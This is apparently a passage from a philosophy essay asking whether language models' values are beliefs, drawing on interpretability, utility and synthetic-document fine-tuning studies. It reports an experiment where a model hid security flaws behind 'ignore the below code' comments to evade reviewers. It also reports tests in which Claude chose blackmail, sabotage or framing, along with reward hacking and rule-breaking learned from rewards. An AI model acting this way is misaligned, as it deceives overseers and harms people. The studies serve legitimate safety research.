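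Researchers can also test whether a model behaves as though it had beliefs, without examining its internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases concerned patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. In three it judged how likely something was, and in thirteen it made a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

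Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision their formula is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)).

The numbers α and β depend on the prompt, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if α is 1.386 and β is 2, the model's threshold for action is 1/3, the value of z at which it says "yes" with probability 0.5. The probability is 0.2 when z is 0.2 and 0.8 when z is 0.5.

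Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula in two domains and tested it in the third. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. A capable model's stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers together.

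Weaker models were less consistent when prompts expressed the same threshold in different ways. Some prompts gave a probability threshold of 33.3%, some made missing a case twice as bad as a false alarm, and some offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. A model that maximises expected value should act at the same degree of belief in all three, but weaker models often bet only at higher confidence. The strongest model largely avoided this.

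These results concern beliefs about kidneys and werewolves, not about what is good. In twelve of the thirteen decisions, the prompt specified the threshold, the costs or the payoffs. In Jeffrey's terms, the researchers supplied the desirabilities and inferred the credences. A model could pass every test without any view on whether screening patients is worthwhile.

The study also shows that a model's beliefs depend partly on the reasoning it has just done. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. If a model has beliefs about what is good, they may also differ from one conversation to the next.

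### Why desires are harder to find

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that if desires are dispositions to act, as the action-based theory holds, some AI agents have them. One of their examples is an agent in a simulated town called Smallville. The agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited other residents and asked what activities they would like. But this desire was a sentence in a text file that the program fed to a language model. Someone could have replaced that sentence with another, so the case is little evidence about any values the model itself acquired in training.

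In Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), this dependence on instructions is one of several reasons for caution.

They add that a model usually starts each conversation afresh, and that the usual training methods may produce shallow, prompt-dependent tendencies rather than a settled set of goals. Their most serious worry is that a small change in a request's wording can change what the model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means.

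Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires, so the agent that plays chess in one conversation has no interest in the poetry written in another. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the varied behaviour. They regard the question as open, although they find it hard to dismiss coding agents that plan, test and revise their work over many steps.

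If a model's values were beliefs about what is good, researchers could apply the standards for belief to them, which would remove some of this difficulty. They would still have to show that the beliefs cause the model to act.

### What would show that a value is a belief?

If the model that protects medical records does so because it believes secrecy is good, four things should be true of it.

The model should represent "secrecy is good" the way it represents other claims it takes to be true. A probe trained on facts about cities and numbers should also work, at least roughly, on this sentence and its negation.

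The belief should be connected by inference to other judgements of value. If a model comes to doubt that secrecy is good, it should become less sure that a hospital was right to refuse a family's request for records, but its judgements about unrelated matters should stay the same.

If a model's belief about what is good drives what it does, changing that belief should change its choices, including choices in tasks that never mention goodness. If its choices stay the same, the model resembles Sam, the student who became sure that he had a reason to stop torturing animals but had no desire to stop.

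Finally, a model's belief about what is good has to differ from knowledge of what people call good. A model learns to predict human writing, so it must represent what people approve of. It can do this without believing that those things are good, just as a historian can know what the Spartans admired without admiring it too.

A model with only a disposition to keep records secret would keep them secret, and might accurately describe itself as doing so, but its choices would not depend on any representation of secrecy as good.

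### Does a model represent "good" as it represents "true"?

The most direct evidence comes from *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), which found a direction in a model's activations using only the model's value judgements. This direction was almost perfectly aligned with a separately found direction that distinguished true statements from false ones. It also matched a direction for whether individual words are positive or negative. The paper calls the shared direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to encode both how positive something is and whether the model agrees with a statement.

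One would expect this if judging something good were a way of judging something true, but also if the model had a general signal for approval, which rises for kind deeds, pleasant words and correct answers alike. Sentences such as "torture is wrong" can distinguish these explanations. That sentence is true but describes something bad, so a truth signal should be high and an approval signal low. "Torture is admirable" is false but contains a positive word. The failures with negated facts show how easily a probe can seem right until someone tests it on sentences that have one property but not the other.

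Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, separated several kinds of goodness. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action varied independently of the grammar. For example, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" appeared in correct English and in versions with more and more mistakes, as did a sentence about selling fake cancer medicine. People easily kept morality and grammar apart, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their ratings of the two, but some models did this much worse.

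| Model | Correlation between its own moral and grammar ratings | Its grammar ratings against human grammar ratings | Its grammar ratings against human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

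Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, rated sentences for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in villages.

Another 68 sentences mentioned an object, such as a watch, in the background of a good or bad action. When Qwen2.5 7B rated the objects alone, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with their prices. When the objects appeared in the sentences, the ratings' correlation with price fell to 0.24, while their correlation with the morality of the action was 0.73. But neither bad grammar nor high prices had much effect on the moral ratings.

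Cho and colleagues next intervened on three open models. They found a moral direction d by subtracting the average activations for immoral sentences from those for moral ones, and scaling the result to length 1. They then replaced each activation x with

x − k · (d · x) · d.

Setting k = 1 removes the component along the moral direction, and setting k = 2 reverses it. Removing the direction in Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios, so the model was using the direction to make moral judgements. The same kind of intervention improved its grammar ratings and raised the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as high as 0.55.

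This shows that a model can use a representation of moral goodness, but unlike a belief, the representation spreads to unrelated judgments. The fact that someone sold fake medicine is no evidence that the clock on the wall was cheap. A general approval signal explains the mistake more easily than a set of separate beliefs about moral, grammatical and economic value. But the signal isn't simple, because the moral and economic readings were negatively correlated in the middle layers of all three open models, with a correlation as low as −0.80 in Qwen2.5 7B.

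The evidence is also weaker for better models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept morality and grammar apart in their ratings about as well as people did. Cho and colleagues could not examine the internals of these closed models, but separate embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into numbers, still mixed the two. The open models also mixed different kinds of value before developers had trained them to follow instructions, so some of the confusion probably comes from ordinary text, which uses the word "good" for many kinds of value. All these tests used ratings, and none tested whether a model would choose a different action after researchers removed its moral direction.

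### Coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), studied choices instead. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000, getting a coffee mug, or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked 18 open and 5 closed models to choose between pairs of them. Each comparison ran 20 times, with each outcome listed first in half of the runs. They then looked for a utility for each outcome that would predict the choices. In their formula, outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

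Pr(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of comparisons not used in the fitting, against 50.3% for a program that chose at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, and the values they gave intermediate steps better matched the rewards those steps led to.

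Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the utilities fitted from a model's choices, using its activations for each outcome. The probes did little better than chance in a model with one billion parameters, but in larger models they came close to matching the fitted utilities. This suggests that the larger models' activations contain information about the utilities, but it doesn't show that the models use that information to choose.

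These findings fit evaluative beliefs and bare desires equally well. Weatherson's conversion turns any bounded set of desirabilities into credences about goodness, so we can't tell from even perfectly coherent choices which of the two a model has. Jeffrey's formula requires any rational agent, including a Humean one, to value gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes and means by their ends. The internal probes found something closer to a desirability, V(A), than to a credence that A is good. It would be evidence of such a credence only if the same information also appeared when the model judged whether "A is good" is true.

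Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to match its preferences to those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model may have learned general claims about value and applied them to new cases, or it may only have acquired a disposition that generalises, as when a dog trained not to take food from one table also leaves food on other tables alone.

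The link with open-ended choices was moderate. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, this Llama model scored 36.6% on their measure of how far it maximised its utilities, and 30.0% after the retraining. Larger models chose their highest-utility option more often. So the fitted utilities predict choices between listed pairs much better than they predict a small model's open-ended answers.

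### A "value axis" that tracks success

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state s is the total reward the system can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

value(s) = E(r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … | s), with γ between 0 and 1.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something similar in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They generated 300 conversations in which a player had to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and received only +1 or −1 as feedback. They then compared the model's activations just before and just after the player satisfied the rule, using only cases where the player had already discovered it. The average difference gave them a direction that also worked for rules they had not used to find it.

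The direction also worked on tasks unlike this game. On hard mathematics problems, the model's activation along it was higher when the model said its answer was correct, and dropped just before the model interrupted itself with "wait" or "actually". It was also higher for working code than for scrambled code. Steering towards high value made the model stick to its approach and explain less, while steering towards low value made it backtrack and try something else. Jiang and colleagues note a similar "functional welfare axis" that Han and colleagues found in models trained by reinforcement learning.

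Despite its name, the axis is much closer to expected reward than to a belief about the good. It tracks whether the model's current strategy will succeed, whatever the strategy's goal, so it is more like a factual belief about means than a view about which ends are worth having. For example, a model helping a thief copy medical records could score high on the axis if the copying were going well.

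The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick one favourite word from a list. The favourite word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. But the increase appeared only when the model produced the word, not when the word was in the user's list of options. Steering a listed option towards high value didn't make the model choose it more often, as it should have if the axis encoded how good the model thought each option was.

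When the researchers asked the models to use their favourite word in naming variables, the models wrote code with fewer comments, as though they had become more confident in it. Models trained to avoid a word did the opposite. Since liking a word such as "accordion" is no reason to think that one's code is right, this looks like a signal that spreads by association, as in the confusion of grammar with morality. That would be less surprising on the reward-based theories of desire that Schroeder and Railton defend than on Gregory's. However, Jiang and colleagues studied mainly one small model and built the axis from artificial conversations, so they warn that it may include artefacts of their method.

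### Whose opinion does the model represent?

If researchers find that a model represents the claim that secrecy is good, that representation might be the model's own view, or a record of what patients, doctors or developers think. Research on factual beliefs shows that models keep track of different points of view. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used stories in which a character may be wrong about what has happened. Many attention heads carried information about what had really happened. Most carried none about what the character believed, but a group in the middle layers did, and probes on those heads were more than 80% accurate.

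Language models can keep track of both what someone believes and what is true without storing the two in separate places. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red," and the models could answer questions about Anna and about the cup. Steele and colleagues found that both answers pass through a shared slot, and that a separate mechanism selects which one goes in. When they put the part of the activations that carried Anna's belief into the computation about the real cup, the answer moved 87% to 95% of the way to the colour Anna believed it was. This held in three models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The selecting mechanism did not transfer in this way.

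If values work like colours, finding "good" in the slot with a probe doesn't show whether the model thinks secrecy is good or is about to report that doctors think so. Researchers would also have to find the mechanism that selects the point of view. But values may not work like colours, because a story can establish that the cup is red but can rarely establish whether secrecy is good in the same way.

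In most of the evidence so far, it is unclear whether a model is expressing its own view or predicting what people would say. A model that rates selling fake medicine as immoral could be doing either. Cho and colleagues asked for ratings in much the same words they had used with human participants, and they measured success by agreement with people. The moral direction they found could therefore represent what people call good rather than what the model believes is good.

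### Stated values and choices

A model's statements about value sometimes differ from its choices. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, models denied, when asked directly, that they would rank one group's lives above another's. But the researchers fitted utilities to many separate choices and used them to calculate the rate at which a model would trade lives in one country for lives in another. The rates were unequal, and some models also favoured AIs over animals.

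One explanation is that the models believe all lives are equally valuable but that this belief has little influence on their choices, as with Sam. Another is that the models have learned to say "all lives are equal" because people approve of it, without believing it. On either explanation, a value the models express does not govern their choices. A defender of evaluative beliefs could reply that forced choices can make a slight habit look like a preference, because someone who thinks two outcomes equally good still has to pick one when the only permitted answers are "A" and "B". Presenting the options in both orders removes the effect of habits about position, but not of a slight tendency to pick a familiar country's name.

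For factual beliefs, by contrast, Smolin and Wilder found that the probability a capable model states predicts its decisions well. If its statements about value predicted its choices much less well, that would be some reason to think it doesn't store values the way it stores facts. The comparison isn't quite fair, since developers train models much harder on what to say about the worth of human lives than on what to say about werewolves.

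Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, avoid such loaded topics. They have models choose between two profiles that differ on several graded attributes, then compare the attribute a model names as most important with the one that best explains its choices. The same design could measure this gap for values, using profiles that differ in privacy, honesty and cost. A mismatch would be ambiguous, since a model could act on its belief about what is good but misreport which belief it acted on. Researchers would have to change the belief to resolve the ambiguity.

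### An experiment to separate beliefs from dispositions

Researchers could start with two copies of a model. They would reward one whenever it keeps medical records secret, and train the other on documents that assume secrecy is good, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. The two copies would need to behave alike before the main test. Either copy might not have the kind of value its training suggests, since rewards might produce a belief and documents might produce only a habit.

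The researchers would next train a probe for truth on factual sentences from many subjects, including negated sentences. They would apply it to "keeping these records secret is good", its negation, "most people think that keeping these records secret is good" and "my developers reward secrecy". The probe would also have to rate sentences like "torture is wrong" as true, or it might be detecting approval instead of truth.

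Then they would steer the model to make it less confident that secrecy is good, while checking that its readings for the other two claims stayed the same. They would watch its choices in realistic tasks that mention neither goodness nor approval. They would also ask it related questions, such as whether the hospital was right to turn the family away, and unrelated ones, such as the price of a watch. Finally, they would steer the model equally hard in a random direction and along a direction for approval, to see whether any large disturbance had the same effect.

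If V(A) = P(Å), as the desire-as-belief thesis holds, the model should switch from secrecy to a rival option, such as helping a medical researcher, at the point where it becomes more confident that the rival is good than that secrecy is. The predictions below use invented numbers.

| Credence that secrecy is good, after steering | Choice if credence in the rival's goodness is 0.8 | Choice if it is 0.6 |
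|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Secrecy | Secrecy |
| 0.7 | Rival | Secrecy |
| 0.5 | Rival | Rival |

This test works only if the probe's readings behave like probabilities and the two options are about equally important, because the simple thesis fails when one good is much larger than another. The fact that the model chooses an option also must not be evidence that the option is good, or Price's conditional formula would give different predictions. A model with a bare disposition to choose secrecy might change its answers about whether secrecy is good, but it would still choose secrecy in every row.

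A positive result would still not refute Hume, because a model with a basic desire for whatever is good and a belief that secrecy is good would switch at the same points. To test for this, researchers could look for a second intervention that leaves the belief in place but stops it from affecting choices. If the model still judged that secrecy is good and drew the usual conclusions, but was no longer motivated to keep the records secret, belief and desire would be distinct states in that model, as Humeans hold. If every attempt to remove the motivation also removed the judgement, the anti-Humean would have the better explanation.

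## Do values implanted in a language model as beliefs give way to evidence and argument?

Researchers can use synthetic document fine-tuning to make a language model believe false things about baking, gravity or the news. A developer could use the same method to teach a model that keeping medical records secret is good. Most of the experiments so far concern facts, so applying their results to values requires some inference.

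### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, first write a detailed description of a world in which the claim they want to implant is true. In one such world, bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake, instead of the correct 350°F, and put frozen butter in the batter. The researchers then list the key facts in the description. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles, proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them to remove inconsistencies. The researchers then train the target model to predict the text of these documents, usually about 40,000 of them, just as it was first trained on ordinary text.

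Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these steps, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim when people asked about other things. A model taught about secrecy this way might lecture people on privacy when they asked for a recipe.

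To implant a value, developers could generate hospital handbooks, memoirs and court opinions that all take it for granted that secrecy is good.

### Which implanted facts survive a challenge

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim across many contexts. In their hardest test, they described the true and false versions of a claim to the model and asked it to reason about which was more likely. The less plausible the false version was, the less likely the model was to choose it. A model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the cubic law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when it compared the two versions.

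Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They then challenged the model by telling it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that agreed with the claim, or had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim for four turns and point out contradictions that followed from it.

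| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Could a purpose-built probe tell it from a true claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
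| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often broke | Yes |

In the debates, the trained models often tried to persuade their opponent of the false claim by citing details from the invented world. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). None of the methods consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it reasoned about the oven temperature for the cake, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

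Ordinary truth probes, trained on unrelated facts, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The last column of the table comes from a stricter test on a smaller model. The researchers trained a probe to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true claims, including true claims implanted in the same way. Even where this probe succeeded, the model may still have believed the falsehoods. For example, the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

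Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to challenge as a success, because they wanted to know how deeply they could implant a belief. The same result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence could correct a model's values, because the implanted claims were false and the model usually kept believing them after an opponent rightly disputed them in debate.

Another experiment suggests that the model's belief didn't rest on weighing testimony. If it had, one might defend the model on the grounds that a person who had read 40,000 documents that agreed with one another could reasonably distrust a single critic. A model with a credence of 0.9999 would also doubt its critics long before it doubted its belief. But Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A model asked whether the labelled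 documents were trustworthy easily recognised that they were not, yet training on them still implanted all but the obvious errors about as firmly as before. Training failed to implant the claims only when the researchers used example conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true.

So this kind of training can produce a belief whether or not the text is good evidence for it. The model's other beliefs heavily affect how well the new one holds up. The probability the original model gave to a false claim, relative to the true one, explained nearly 60% of the variation in most of the later tests.

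If values behave the same way, the belief that cruelty to patients is good would be hard to implant and easy to dislodge. The belief that privacy always outweighs medical research conflicts with less of what the model has learned, so it would be much easier to implant, and argument might then have little effect on it. If developers make a mistake about values, it seems more likely to be of this subtler kind.

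### What carries over to values

Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test beliefs about value. A cubic law of gravity conflicts with what the model has learned about planetary orbits, whereas a claim that privacy outweighs research conflicts mainly with other value judgements, on which the people who wrote the model's training text disagreed. The claim about privacy should therefore be easier to implant than a false law of physics, and harder to refute.

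It is also harder to tell what a model has learned when the documents teach a value rather than a fact. Someone who learns that all bakers use 450°F will recommend 450°F, so it matters little whether the model has learned that cakes should be baked at that temperature or only that bakers use it. But a model that reads thousands of documents in praise of secrecy may learn only that people value secrecy, without coming to believe that it is good.

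Even with factual claims, small models only partly succeed in changing related beliefs while leaving unrelated ones alone. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a three-billion-parameter model changed its related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An eight-billion-parameter model kept the unrelated beliefs more stable, but didn't always change the related ones. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The effect was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still influenced how the models behaved in a separate test of gender bias.

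Wang and colleagues found the most troubling difference between belief and conduct. They instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, and implanted the false belief that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments, as if it believed they would hide the flaws. Yet when it compared the true and false versions of the claim, it almost always recognised the false one.

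This resembles Gregory's former yoga student, who still finds herself thinking that she has a class on Wednesday. If values can persist in the same way, an argument might convince a model that secrecy is wrong in some case. The model might then say so when asked but still refuse requests for the records. Developers who checked only its stated opinion would think they had corrected it.

### Teaching a model that it dislikes lying

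One proposal is to implant beliefs about the model itself, such as "I am an aligned model" or "I really don't like lying". By analogy, a person who believes that she values honesty usually believes it because she does value it. But a person who thinks of herself as honest for long enough may also become more honest, especially in large decisions that she makes by reflecting on her principles. A very capable model would face many such decisions, so its beliefs about itself might matter more than its habits.

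"I dislike lying" and "lying is bad" are different beliefs, and the desire-as-belief thesis concerns only the second. A habitual liar can know that she enjoys lying and still believe that it is bad. Someone who knows that she hates lying can think her dislike is a silly inhibition. So even if the thesis is true, a model that learned that it dislikes lying would not gain a desire to be honest from this unless it also took its dislike as a sign that lying is bad.

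A belief about oneself might still produce the desire in a different way. A language model writes by predicting text, so if the documents lead it to believe that the assistant dislikes lying, it may predict honest replies and therefore write them, which would make the documents' claim true.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments with documents about Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means to exploit flaws in how developers score its work. The documents discussed the tendency but did not demonstrate it. Training on them could make reward hacking either more or less common. A Humean can easily accept this result, because a description of an agent shaped the agent's dispositions, and this need not have involved any belief about what is good.

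The two beliefs would also respond to different evidence. If a user shows the model transcripts in which it lied, it has reason to doubt that it dislikes lying, but no reason to doubt that lying is bad. If a philosopher argues that it is right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, the model may revise its view of lying while its view of itself stays the same. A value that rested only on the model's self-image would therefore be fairly safe from clever moral arguments, but good moral arguments couldn't correct it either. A user could still attack it by telling the model that its honesty is only a performance, and each real lie would be evidence that the user was right.

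The model also has to apply the description to itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the character that Anthropic, Claude's developer, wants Claude to have. The models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a publicly released model. A model can learn what Claude values without fully treating those values as its own.

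### Does it help to teach the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on good conduct alone with training that included ethical reasoning. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows the average share of cases in which the model took one of these actions after different kinds of further training.

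| Further training | Unethical choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faces a similar temptation and resists it | 15% |
| Similar transcripts with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A set of those transcripts about three times as large | about 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

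Kutasov and colleagues produced the transcripts with more reasoning by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as one to think carefully about the right course of action and avoid deception, which they removed before training. The advice transcripts are the most striking, because the assistant in them never faces a temptation itself and they contained only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set. The researchers conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone.

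The last row complicates this conclusion. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles. The prompt for the earlier drafts had already encouraged such advice, yet training on those drafts achieved little. The quality of the answers therefore seems to matter a great deal, and its effect is hard to separate from the effect of including reasons.

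Even if the reasons alone were responsible, the result wouldn't show that the model's values are beliefs. A reason draws attention to what matters in a case, so a model that reads that blackmail is wrong because it coerces people may acquire a broad aversion to coercion, which is a Humean desire. If the value depends on a belief in the reason, it should weaken when someone refutes the reason. The reason should not be purely factual, since a Humean could then say that the model had only changed its beliefs about how to get what it still desired. Researchers could teach one model to keep patients' records secret because patients have a right to decide who knows about their bodies, and teach another the same rule with no explanation. They could then argue to both models that no such right exists. If the first model relaxed the rule and the second didn't, the first model's commitment to the rule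 would depend at least partly on the reason.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closer to isolating the effect of reasons. They trained a small open model separately on three constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave, each containing the same five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second told the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of them from the fifth, which was to favour America. The models learned these justifications well enough to cite them when explaining their choices.

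The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. The models learned to break them whichever justification they had, and the justification made little difference in other tests of honesty and misconduct. Khursheed and colleagues contrast this with the finding by Li and colleagues (2026) that explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

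These results don't necessarily conflict. Rewarding a model for a harmful answer gives it no evidence that the answer is good, so we shouldn't expect a well-supported belief to resist reward any better than a mere habit. The American justification is also a poor example of a moral reason, because it makes avoiding harm a means to national advantage.

After this training, the models usually reasoned that their rules did not cover the request, rather than arguing that harm was acceptable. For instance, they would describe a weapon as too small to count. The original model reasoned this way much less often after the same rewards. A model can therefore keep its belief about what is good but stop acting on it, because it has adopted a convenient belief about the case at hand. Developers who wanted to protect a value would also have to protect the model's judgement about facts.

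### Persuasion within a conversation

A conversation does not change a model's parameters. If a user convinces a model that secrecy is wrong, the next conversation starts from the old view unless the system carries notes over or developers retrain the model. A change that lasts one conversation is of limited use for correcting a mistake, but it may be enough for someone who wants to misuse the model.

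Beliefs a model takes from its prompt also seem weaker than beliefs in its weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* describes an attempt to train a model to believe whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than listing the facts in an ordinary model's prompt, but the resulting beliefs held up less well under several turns of push-back than beliefs from synthetic document fine-tuning.

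*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested moral views that models already had from their ordinary training. The researchers used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety questions. Another model tried to change the first model's position over ten rounds, using one of five persuasion techniques. The researchers then measured what the first model said and what it did, for example which software tool it chose when different tools implied different moral positions. The table compares two of the techniques, giving information and appealing to the views of prominent people.

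| Model | Changed its stated view: information | Changed its stated view: prominent people | Changed its behaviour: information | Changed its behaviour: prominent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 64.4% | 43.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2% | 15.1% | 37.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 42.2% | 25.0% | 21.1% |

These moral views look much less stable than the implanted facts that survived four turns of debate, although the models and measures differ too much for a close comparison. The models may have been less sure of their moral views, which would be reasonable for hard dilemmas.

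However, the numbers don't look much like a response to evidence. If models revised their views because they had learned something relevant, information should usually work better than a list of famous supporters. For two of the four models, information changed stated views no more often than the list did. The persuader was also trying to change the model's mind, so only the content of its arguments should have counted.

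The models' behaviour followed their stated views only loosely. Appeals to prominent people changed Claude's stated view less often than any other technique, but changed its behaviour most often. When Geng and colleagues varied conversation length for GPT-5 and Claude, stated views changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. The models could have conceded the point early out of politeness, but politeness alone would not easily explain why a model then chose a different tool.

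Tests in which a model only reads a text give a cleaner comparison, because the model has no persuader to agree with. Geng and colleagues had six models read long texts by or about political and historical figures, then asked them about issues such as gun control. Stated views changed in 6.7% to 27.2% of cases, depending on the model, and behaviour changed in 9.1% to 25.6%. Some of the change therefore does not depend on a persuader, although a model may also be continuing the style or opinions of the text it has just read.

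To test whether a model has revised a belief or is just agreeing with the user, researchers could give it a strong and a weak argument for the same conclusion, equally long and insistent. They could do the same for the opposite conclusion, and include a conversation on an irrelevant topic to see how often its answers change for no reason. A model that revises its beliefs should respond more to the strong argument than to the weak one, for both conclusions. Its new view should also affect related judgements and later tasks that give no hint of what the user wants to hear. If only its reply to the user changes, it is probably just agreeing.

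### Should developers want values that argument can change?

The answer depends partly on how often developers choose the right values and how well the model judges arguments. Suppose that the implanted value is right with probability q. If it is wrong, argument will correct it with probability c, and if it is right, argument will undo it with probability b. Being open to argument makes the model more likely to end up with the right value only if

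(1 − q) · c > q · b.

If q is 0.9, being open to argument is better only if c is more than nine times b. With c at 0.5 and b at 0.05, it is slightly better, because the overall probability of correcting a bad value is 0.05 and that of ruining a good one is 0.045. If b rises to 0.1, the probability of ruining a good value rises to 0.09, and a fixed value is better. So the better developers are at choosing values, the better the model has to be at telling good arguments from bad ones for openness to be an improvement.

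People who want to misuse a model can also try many times. If each bad argument has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred will succeed is about 63%. People can repeat good arguments too, but fewer have a reason to.

However, a model that applies a wrong value in millions of conversations could do more harm than one that a user occasionally talks out of a good value. Developers can correct a fixed value by retraining the model, but they have to notice the mistake first. A model that can recognise a good objection might tell them about it.

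Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) combines openness with limits. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and it plays a large part in Claude's training. An article in Lawfare explains that the document distinguishes between giving Claude clear rules and cultivating good judgement it can apply in context, and that Anthropic mostly chooses judgement. Anthropic adds in its summary that Claude should be able to make good decisions amid moral uncertainty and disagreement.

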